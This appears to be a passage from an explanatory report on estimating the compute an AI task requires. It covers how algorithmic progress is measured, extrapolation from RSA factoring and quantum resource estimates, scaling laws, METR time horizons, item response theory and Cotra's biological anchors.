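When the gain depends on scale, it also depends on which year's performance one uses for the comparison. Suppose a developer has 10²⁴ FLOP and can use either of the invented methods in the table. The old method reaches level 20 with that much compute, and the new one needs only 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the same level, so the gain is a factor of 10,000. But the new method reaches level 24 with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the old one would need 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP to match that, so the gain measured at level 24 is a factor of 63,000.

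Ho raises this problem in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. One can compare the methods of 2020 and 2024 by asking how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, or how much less the 2024 methods need to match 2020 performance. He says that people often confuse the two, and that hardly any reliable experiments show how much they differ. Calculating effective compute for an untried task requires the first figure, which records of falling compute requirements don't provide.

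The measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the performance threshold, even within one field. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same rate in image classification at two accuracies, but Ho cites later work by Erdil and Besiroglu in which the time for the required compute to halve varied by up to a factor of ten with the accuracy chosen. They fitted one statistical model to all the accuracies to get a single rate. This method assumes a particular relationship between compute and performance, and it needs more good data than researchers usually have.

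Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme example of how measured progress can depend on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few parts of the network work on each token. Compared with an LSTM, the series gains about 63 per cent in efficiency each year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer is a constant factor of two, so the yearly gain is zero. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with scale, to 7-fold or more, so the true yearly gain over an ordinary transformer may be above zero. It can still be much smaller than the gain over an LSTM.

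A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by moving the base year to the present and re-estimating the task's requirement with current methods. The gain so far is then a factor of one by definition, so the forecaster has to make assumptions only about future gains. This doesn't help with a published estimate in 2020 FLOP unless somebody redoes it.

### When the old method stops improving

Some methods stop getting better however much compute they receive, so the gain from replacing them can't be expressed as an amount of extra compute. Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy about Cotra's report, that this is normal when AI moves from one basic approach to another. Yudkowsky points out that in 2006, making a neural network wider hardly helped, and networks with many layers failed to train because the error signals faded away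 or blew up as they passed back through the layers. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 separate models, at a time when nobody had a standard way to turn that much effort into one better model.

Cotra estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky tests this estimate by applying it to the past, and he finds the implications absurd. If the estimate were right, developers could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, without the transformer or any technique invented after 2017. They could also have reached professional-level Go with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

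A factor of two is much too low for the GPT-2 example. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The LSTM was still improving at the largest size they tested, which supports a large but finite gain. However, their curves assume that both designs would eventually approach the same minimum error. If the LSTM levels off above that minimum, no amount of compute would let it match a good enough transformer, and experiments this small can't rule that out. The Go example is harder to check because nobody has tried to match modern Go programs with 2006 methods and a huge budget.

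Chess gives a clearer case, in which the compute gain from better algorithms depends on the level of play being matched. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a much later program that could have won it with about 50 times less compute. But he said there is basically no answer to how much compute Fritz would need to play as well as the programs of 2015, because one can't scale it up that far.

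Yudkowsky also expects the first human-level AI to come from a method that uses compute quite differently from the one Cotra used for her estimate. The definition of D(T, t) allows for this, since the method that needs the least compute can be very different at different dates. But such a change would make D hard to predict from a steady trend, because past improvements within one paradigm provide little information about when the next paradigm will arrive or how much compute it will save.

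In the same discussion, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether past methods could match modern ones with any reasonable advantage in compute. For example, she asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered people with stock phrases, could compete with GPT-3. Another researcher, Mark Xu, replied that each algorithm has a range within which more compute helps, and that new algorithms matter mainly because they extend that range. He thought one could still estimate how much "2020-FLOPS-equivalent" transformative AI needs, and convert later years' FLOP into this unit at a rate that improves smoothly over time.

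Kosoy asked what the unit meant. She argued that if the algorithms of 2020 run into steep diminishing returns, no realistic amount of 2020 compute equals the compute of a later year. Extending the curve of performance against compute would assume that it stays the same from one paradigm to the next, and she saw no reason why it should. Kokotajlo answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough. "I didn't ask how much, I asked what does it even mean", she wrote. He then referred her to his post about the trillionfold increase in compute and to Cotra's report for the definition, and treated whether 2020 algorithms would work as a separate question.

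The two questions are hard to separate. If Kokotajlo is right that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough, a 2020-equivalent FLOP clearly means a FLOP spent on methods people had in 2020 or could have developed soon after. But if those methods stop improving with more compute before they can do the task, no number of such FLOP would be enough, and the unit has no meaning for this task.

Xu's smooth conversion rate still works despite that, but only as an index. Suppose method B needs 100 times less compute than method A at the highest level A can reach, and method C needs 50 times less than B at the highest level B can reach. Multiplying the two gives 5,000 units of A's compute for each unit of C's, but no amount of compute would let A do what C does. Such an index can show how fast methods have improved, but one can't compare it with an estimate like 10³⁵ FLOP, which is supposed to be an amount of computation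 that would do the job.

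## Estimating an untried task from tasks already done

If nobody has attempted a task, a forecaster has to infer its difficulty from completed tasks. This is easiest when the new task is a larger version of an old one and the same method works at both sizes. The forecaster then needs only one measurement of the computing resources used and a formula for how that amount grows with the size of the task.

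### Factoring a larger number

RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can split a public number into its two prime factors. Many RSA keys have 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. The best known method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve. In its sieving stage, computers collect a huge number of equations among small primes. In its linear algebra stage, they look for a combination of those equations that reveals the factors. For a large number N, the running time grows roughly as

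exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula describes growth, so a real computation has to set the scale. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020) gives the cost of factoring RSA-250, a challenge number with 250 digits, as roughly 2,700 core-years, meaning the work of one processor core for 2,700 years. Sieving took 2,450 of them.

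| Number | Bits | Exponent in the formula | Cost relative to RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 54.8 | 1 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 55.8 | 2.6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| A 2,048-bit key | 2,048 | 81.0 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |

Breaking a 2,048-bit key should therefore take about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ core-years. At an assumed price of one cent per core-hour, that would cost $56 quadrillion, about 500 times the world's annual economic output.

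Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, breaking the record RSA-250 had held since February 2020, according to Gudipati (2026), *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, a note on one of the two factors. The blog post *New RSA number factored* rates a key the size of RSA-260 at 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ keys. The formula rates a 2,048-bit key about 36 bits higher. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) adds that RSA-896 has since been factored, also on GPUs. A 2,048-bit key is still 35 billion times harder than RSA-896 by the formula.

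Such formulas work well when the numbers are close in length. *CUDA-MPQS* lists two factorisations by Ben Buhrow with an older method, the quadratic sieve. A 140-digit number took 1,791 core-hours and a 150-digit number took 11,664, or 6.5 times as many. The formula for that method, exp[√(ln N × ln ln N)], predicts a factor of 5.8. Different settings or processors may explain some of the difference. But a formula that underestimated by that much for every ten digits would be too low by a factor of about 65 over the 367 digits between RSA-250 and a 2,048-bit key.

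The constant 1.923 is another source of error. Theorists derived it for numbers that grow without limit, and its effective value at any real size differs slightly. The extrapolation assumes this difference is the same at 829 and 2,048 bits. If the effective constant were 0.05 lower at the larger size, the estimate would fall eightfold.

Neither error would put breaking a 2,048-bit key within anyone's budget. But the assumption that attackers will keep using the number field sieve could be badly wrong.

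### A task that gets easier before anyone can do it

In 1994 Peter Shor published a method for factoring on a quantum computer whose number of steps grows only about as fast as the cube of the number of bits. No existing quantum computer could run it on a 2,048-bit key, but researchers can write out the entire computation and work out how large a machine it would need and how long it would take. They count qubits and days instead of money because nobody sells such machines. Most of the qubits correct errors, so one logical qubit can take hundreds or thousands of physical ones.

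Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the job would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed that one operation in a thousand fails, that a round of error correction takes a microsecond, and that each qubit connects only to its neighbours on a grid. They compared this with a 2012 estimate by Austin Fowler and colleagues, who made nearly the same assumptions and arrived at a billion qubits running for 1.1 days. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept the 2019 assumptions and estimated that fewer than a million qubits could finish in less than a week. Nobody ran the computation between 2012 and 2025, but the estimated number of qubits fell a thousandfold, halving about every 16 months.

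The fall in qubits looks much smaller when measured in qubit-days, the number of qubits multiplied by the days they are in use. The 2019 design needs 5.9 million qubit-days. Gidney's detailed figures for 2025 are about 898,000 qubits for 4.96 days, or 4.5 million qubit-days, which is only a quarter less. His design saves qubits partly by using more Toffoli gates, 6.5 billion instead of 2.7 billion. That is a good trade if the main obstacle is building a large machine at all, but it would help somebody renting time on one much less.

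Gidney also wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) described a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits and a running time of about a month. It kept Gidney's error rate and timing but allowed connections between qubits that are further apart, so that one block of error-correcting code can protect many logical qubits. Gidney's statement was therefore correct, but anyone who used it as a lower limit on the machine's size would have been wrong by a factor of ten within a year.

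*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) changes the hardware more radically. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit in which bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, are very rare. The design needs 22,593 cat qubits for 3.14 days if each qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If that interval is only an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits.

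| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Million qubit-days | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 5.9 | Neighbours on a grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 | Same as 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | under 0.1 million | about a month | about 3 | Longer connections |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 | Almost no bit flips |
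| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days | 2.7 | Same as 2019 |

The last row comes from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, in which Sharma and Lau (2026) returned to Gidney's hardware and found savings in the arithmetic. Their running time is little more than half of his, but mostly because they calculate time differently. Under their timing model, his design takes 3.10 days, so theirs is only about 14 per cent faster. The choice of machine matters far more, since the same circuit would take 29 years on one compact machine design that uses neutral atoms as qubits.

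Strictly, none of these methods is in K(2026), because building the machine would take further research. The estimates allow for hypothetical research on the hardware, and each specifies what that research has to achieve. This makes them unusually clear for estimates of something nobody has done. They can be this clear because every step of the factoring method is known, which isn't true of most tasks people hope to do with AI.

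### Extrapolating from smaller neural networks

When a neural network has to learn the task, forecasters can extrapolate from smaller networks. They train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, measure each model's prediction error (or loss), and fit a curve known as a scaling law, often of the form

error = floor + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A and α are fitted to the data, and the floor is again the error that no amount of compute removes.

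Suppose that models trained with 10¹⁸, 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP have errors of 3.0, 2.4 and 2.1. Each thousandfold increase in compute halves the distance to a floor of 1.8, so a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP should have an error of 1.95, and reaching 1.9 would take 5.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the third error were 2.11 instead of 2.10, the predicted error at 10²⁷ FLOP would rise only to 1.97, but the compute needed to reach 1.9 would rise 24-fold, to 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Close to the floor, a scaling law can therefore give a good estimate of the error for a given amount of compute but a poor estimate of the compute needed for a given error, which is the estimate needed to measure difficulty.

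The first kind of prediction has worked in practice. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But a curve describes only one training recipe, so the small runs no longer show how the large one will perform if the developer changes the design or the data between them. For example, data filtering helps small runs and can hurt large ones.

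Even if the error is predicted perfectly, nobody can tell from it whether the model can do a given job, and this last part of the estimate is the weakest. Suppose a job has 50 steps, all of which must be right. If better training raises the success rate per step from 90 per cent to 97 and then to 99, the success rate for the whole job rises from 0.5 per cent to 22 and then to 61. Somebody who tried the first model on the job 100 times would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that models like it were far from being able to do the job.

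That calculation assumes that steps fail independently, but in practice they don't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups, each with four versions of the same problem. On a single try, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 per cent right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2 per cent. Under the strictest score, a model passes a group only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 right answers. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed 70 per cent of the groups and Claude Opus 5.5 would have passed 23 per cent. They actually passed 92 and 63 per cent.

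The models did better than the simple calculation predicted because their failures cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. An estimate of a model's success at a long job based only on its average success rate per step could therefore be far off, and in this case it was too low.

Success also depends on how people use the finished model. By the strictest score, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8 per cent of the groups when it answered without reasoning first, and 45 per cent at high reasoning effort. Both results came from the same network with the same prediction error, so no curve that converts prediction error alone into success could give both. There is also no standard correction for reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of another Google model, Gemini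 4 Carbon, its score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on questions about what a picture shows.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

A different approach is to put all tasks on one scale and see how far up it models have got. METR's scale is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks without such attempts.

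Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). On average, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days.

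The horizon for an 80 per cent success rate is four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50 per cent. If the factor is five, o3's 80 per cent horizon is 22 minutes, and β is about 0.86. The curve then gives o3 a 22 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 2 per cent chance of completing one that takes 167 hours, a month of work. It also implies a 99 per cent horizon of half a minute, but Kwa and colleagues say they have too few data to measure even a 95 per cent horizon with confidence.

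To forecast an untried task, one estimates how long it would take a person and extends the trend in horizons to that length. A month of work is 91 times o3's horizon, or 6.5 doublings away. At 207 days per doubling, that takes 3.7 years, until around the turn of 2029. Kwa and colleagues give a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for a one-month horizon. Reaching 80 per cent reliability takes another 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months.

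A big advantage of this method is that it works for tasks no AI can do yet, since people can still be timed on them. It gives only a date, so to get D the forecaster also has to estimate the cost of training a model with that horizon and running it on the task.

The forecast also depends on whose time one measures. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At a doubling every 207 days, that difference moves the forecast by 16 to 28 months. The AI models' results were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. This makes sense because a model, like an outside contractor, starts with no experience of the project.

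Length only partly explains how hard a task is for models, even within METR's collection. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. Their performance improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, so the trend may hold for messy work, but with a shorter horizon.

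### Inferring difficulty from failures

Timing experts is slow and expensive. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, instead infer the difficulty of tasks from which models fail them. They use item response theory, a method that test designers developed for comparing exam questions and students on one scale. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the chance is one half. A computer searches for the values of a, b and θ that best fit a large table of successes and failures, and the table can have gaps. Liu and colleagues had results for only about half of the possible pairs of model and task.

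Suppose three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 succeed at a task 12, 27 and 50 per cent of the time. With a = 1, these rates fit a difficulty of 2. A model with an ability of 4 that has never tried the task should then succeed 88 per cent of the time.

The scale has no natural units, so Liu and colleagues matched it to METR's human times. The logarithm of human time rises roughly linearly with difficulty. The fitted line explains 81 per cent of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. They can use this line to estimate how long a task would take a person, even if nobody has timed it. They find that the horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's figure of seven. They call this independent support, but it is only partly independent because their line is fitted to METR's tasks and times.

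The method also makes it easy to treat different standards of success as different tasks. For each machine learning competition in one of their test collections, Liu and colleagues count submitting a valid entry, beating the median result and winning a medal as three tasks, each with its own difficulty.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model an ability. Models that never took the same test can be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs. This helps track progress over many years, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones start out too hard. But a single difficulty for a whole benchmark hides the differences between its tasks.

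Neither version can estimate the difficulty of a task that every model fails. Suppose the three models in the example each try another task once and all fail. The table shows how likely this result is at different difficulties. The last column converts difficulty into human time, using the rate Liu and colleagues found and an invented baseline of ten minutes for a task of difficulty 0.

| Difficulty | Chance that all three models fail | Human time |
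|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 51 minutes |
| 4 | 82% | 4 hours |
| 7 | 99% | 50 hours |
| 20 | almost 100% | 230 years |

If every model fails a task, a higher difficulty estimate fits the results better, so they put no upper limit on the difficulty. A task of 50 hours and a task of 230 years would produce the same three failures. The fitting method in *BRIDGE* starts from assumptions about which difficulties are plausible, so it would still return an estimate for such a task, but the estimate would depend mostly on those assumptions. Liu and colleagues therefore leave out the tasks in Cybench, a collection of computer security challenges, that none of their models solved.

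Forecasters often care most about these tasks, and transformative AI is the extreme case. An upper limit on its difficulty has to come from other evidence, such as Cotra's comparisons with the brain and with evolution.

### Minute-long questions and day-long problems

Both scales assume that tasks harder for people are generally harder for models. *Humanity's First Exam* contains many exceptions. Kelly and colleagues divided the questions into kinds and compared how well people and models did on each. Models tended to do worse on the kinds that people found easier, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds. For example, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

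The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may exaggerate this. They kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed. The human scores cover 315 candidate questions, while the model scores cover only the 136 of these that passed every check. Most of the human errors were slips, as when three of four people left out or added a letter while listing the capital letters in a sentence. The result shows that there are easy questions that models fail and that these follow a pattern, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

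Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide the opposite case in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists in many fields. They estimate that a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and other physicists considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 right for $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for AI developers, a day of an expert's time costs about $1,300. The $2.33 covers only inference. The first developer to solve these problems this way also had to train the model, though it can spread that cost over everything else the model does.

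GPT-6 Astra took both tests, so its results provide a rough check on human time as a measure of difficulty. On a single try, it correctly answered 96.8 per cent of the simple questions, most of which took people a median of about a minute. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as o3's did in METR's data, it would solve about 13 per cent of eight-hour problems. Its actual success rate on the physics problems was 98 per cent.

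The comparison is unfair to METR, which measured software tasks and never said that its curve would hold across such different work. One test was selected for failures and allowed no tools, while the other allowed tools and accepted only problems whose answers a program could check. But a forecaster who knows only that an untried task would take a person a day, and not whether it is more like the physics or the mugs, could put the chance of success almost anywhere.

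Human time is a loose guide to running costs, too. Per problem, the model produced about 50 times as many tokens in the physics test as it spent on reasoning in the simple one, while the human time rose almost 500-fold. (The two tests used different settings and counted tokens slightly differently.)

None of the five AI systems in the physics test solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Someone setting such a problem can start with the equation and calculate the curve, which is much easier than going the other way. Chandra and colleagues add that the solution plays on the wording of the question. Under item response theory, this problem's difficulty has no upper limit, although its author knew the answer from the start.

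### Recording several features of each task

Some forecasters propose recording several features of each task instead of looking for a single measure of difficulty. People should be able to measure a useful feature before any AI can do the task, and to judge it for tasks outside the collection. Its relation to what AI can do should change steadily over time. Together, the features should explain most of what makes a task hard, so that two tasks with the same values are about equally difficult for a model.

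Human time does well on all but the last of these. That weakness can bias a forecast, because test designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. If most of the two-hour tasks in a collection are tidy in this way, and models do better at tidy tasks, the estimated time horizon will be too long for two-hour tasks in general. Human time is also getting harder to measure, because few professionals will spend weeks on a software project without AI, and those who agree to are no longer working as they normally would.

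Fees for freelance programming jobs were a poor guide to which jobs were hard for AI when researchers tried price as an alternative measure of difficulty. A client may, for example, pay a lot for a simple repair to an important website.

The proposed list therefore includes the cost of labour, the time from start to finish, the value of the result, and how much help a person gave when working with an AI on the task. Forecasters could then check which features predict failure, and examine the tasks with the least accurate predictions to find missing features. The two 2026 tests suggest candidate features such as whether the task depends on looking closely at a picture and whether a program can check the answer.

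More features also make a forecast less reliable. METR's 170 tasks are enough to fit one line, but dividing them by eight features would leave most combinations of features with no tasks. People also know roughly how long work in their own profession takes, so they can tell whether a collection has too many short tasks, but they don't know how real work is spread over eight features at once.

If forecasters want one headline figure, the same proposal favours the combined cost of the people and the AI that did the task. Suppose a programming job in 2026 takes six hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, plus $40 of AI, for a total of $640. A year later, with better AI, a similar job takes two hours plus $60 of AI, for a total of $260. With this measure, people can work with their usual tools, and several people can share a job. It also counts an expert's hour as more than a beginner's.

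The combined cost is close to D(T, t) with labour included, and it changes with the date for the same reasons. Forecasters would therefore need to keep tasks they priced in 2026 separate from those they price in 2027. They could measure the combined cost only after people and AI had done a task together, so they would still need to estimate it for an untried task from the other features.

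## Estimating an untried task from the brain and from evolution

When nobody has done even a small version of a task, failed attempts show only that it takes more resources than people have used so far. A forecaster can still start with a very broad range of possible amounts and narrow it with other evidence. For tasks that need human-level intelligence, some of that evidence comes from biology, since human brains already do those tasks and evolution produced those brains.

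### Equal weight on every factor of ten

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that each problem has a threshold. People who spend less than the threshold get nothing, and people who reach it solve the problem. As a rough first guess, he picks a lowest plausible threshold x and a highest plausible threshold y, and gives every factor of ten between them the same probability. The chance that an amount z is enough is then

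log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

Suppose training a model for an untried task could plausibly take anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Each of the 20 orders of magnitude gets a probability of 5 per cent, and the median is 10³⁵ FLOP. If developers then try everything up to 10²⁷ FLOP and fail, the probability is spread evenly over the remaining 18 orders of magnitude. The chance that the next factor of ten will be enough rises to 1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent, and the median rises to 10³⁶ FLOP.

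At the October 2026 rental price, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $19 billion. If the run has a 1 in 18 chance of success and the model has no other use, a developer should pay for the run only if success is worth more than about $350 billion.

The chance depends heavily on y, the top of the range, which is the part people know least about. If y is 10³⁵, the next factor of ten has a 1 in 8 chance of success, and if y is 10⁶⁵, it has a 1 in 38 chance. Cotton-Barratt also discusses the Pareto distribution, which has no top. Under that distribution, each further factor of ten has the same chance of success however many have failed, but the forecaster has to set that chance by choosing the distribution's shape. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can judge the width of a range more easily than the shape of a curve.

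The calculation also assumes that some amount of compute would work. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged this when a reader asked how long to practise a spell from the Harry Potter books. If the forecaster starts with a 20 per cent chance that no amount would work, the failures up to 10²⁷ FLOP raise it to 22 per cent, and the chance of success within the next factor of ten is 4.3 per cent instead of 5.6.

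Two things make the method less exact for D(T, t) than for Cotton-Barratt's own examples. A failed training run rules out only the training method it used, at that amount of compute, and a better method already known at the time might have worked. The threshold also falls as training methods improve, so a failure at 10²⁷ FLOP in one year doesn't rule out success at 10²⁷ FLOP a few years later.

An even spread is also wrong when people know a slow method that would certainly work. Cotton-Barratt says the probability should then be concentrated near the amount of resources that method needs, because nobody would need to use more. Rerunning evolution on a computer, if it would work, is the closest thing to such a method for human-level intelligence.

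### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's 2020 estimate replaces the even spread with several comparisons to biology, most of which start from the computing power of a brain. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each one carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second, but neuroscientists don't agree on how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce the effect of one signal. In a review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Joe Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 per cent. Cotra takes 10¹⁵ as her central value, which is ten times Moravec's figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's.

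She then multiplies by ten because she expects the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains. The evidence for a factor of ten is loose. Paul Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cotra also checks her scale against animals. It implies the best models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which doesn't seem obviously wrong to her.

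The result is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that a person reads three or four words in that time. A model that does a thousand times more arithmetic per second than a brain, but also reads a thousand times faster, uses the same amount of computation per subjective second as the brain.

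Cotra then estimates the number of parameters. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expects a model working at human speed to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Each parameter therefore accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per subjective second. Her central value of about 30 gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly one per synapse.

Larger networks need more training data. Cotra assumes that a network with P parameters needs K × P^α samples, and in a worked example she sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. A network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would then need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, or about two per parameter.

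The last input is the horizon length, the amount of experience a model needs before the training process can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, feedback arrives after about a second. When it plans a research project, feedback might take months. The full formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation per subjective second and H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds,

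10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra uses a range of values for each input, and her median for horizons of this kind is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about one-seventh as much. Even that would cost $58 quadrillion at the October 2026 rental price, about 500 times the world's annual output. Her estimate assumes the methods of 2020, with two to five years of further work to apply them.

### How long before the feedback comes

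Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers any length from one subjective second to a billion (32 years) plausible, and the required compute rises in direct proportion to the length.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do. Cotra doubts that researchers can design such a learning process by hand, so training would have to find a model that learns well. Evolution did something similar by selecting animals over generations that lasted months or years. It may therefore take months or years of a model's experience to tell whether a small change has made it a better learner.

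She also gives reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for the outcome, as adults praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few long examples, so most of the training can use short ones.

Training compute is very sensitive to that mixture. Suppose a share q of the samples last one second, the same share of the rest last ten seconds, the same share of what remains last a hundred, and so on up to 32 years. The average sample lasts 15 minutes if q is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if q is 20 per cent, so training takes 150,000 times as much compute in the second case.

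The formula also applies to smaller tasks, which allows a partial check. Cotra considers a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with three billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million in 2020. (Her printed formula uses 10¹¹ for the parameter count, which would give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but her answer matches three billion.) Nobody had such a model in 2020, and nobody had a good reason to pay that much for one. The check is weak because any sufficiently high estimate would fit the lack of such a model, but that lack is evidence against very low estimates.

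### The six anchors

Cotra divides the possible horizons into three ranges and treats each as a hypothesis about how much compute a transformative model would need. She adds three hypotheses based on other biological quantities and calls all six "anchors". She weights each anchor by her probability that it describes the workable method that needs the least compute.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of compute | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
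|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
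| Evolution | All computation by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not given | 10% |

The overall median is near 10³⁵ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. Cotra raises this a thousandfold because neural networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

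The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing power but cuts the number of parameters to 750 million, with horizons of one to 32 years, on the reasoning that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design a network in which so few parameters control so much computation. She finds it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how many long samples an ordinary network needs. Her video-game example is evidence against both versions. With one sample per parameter, a model that learned games as fast as a person would have cost less than $3 million to train, yet several groups had tried to build fast-learning models and had not matched human speed.

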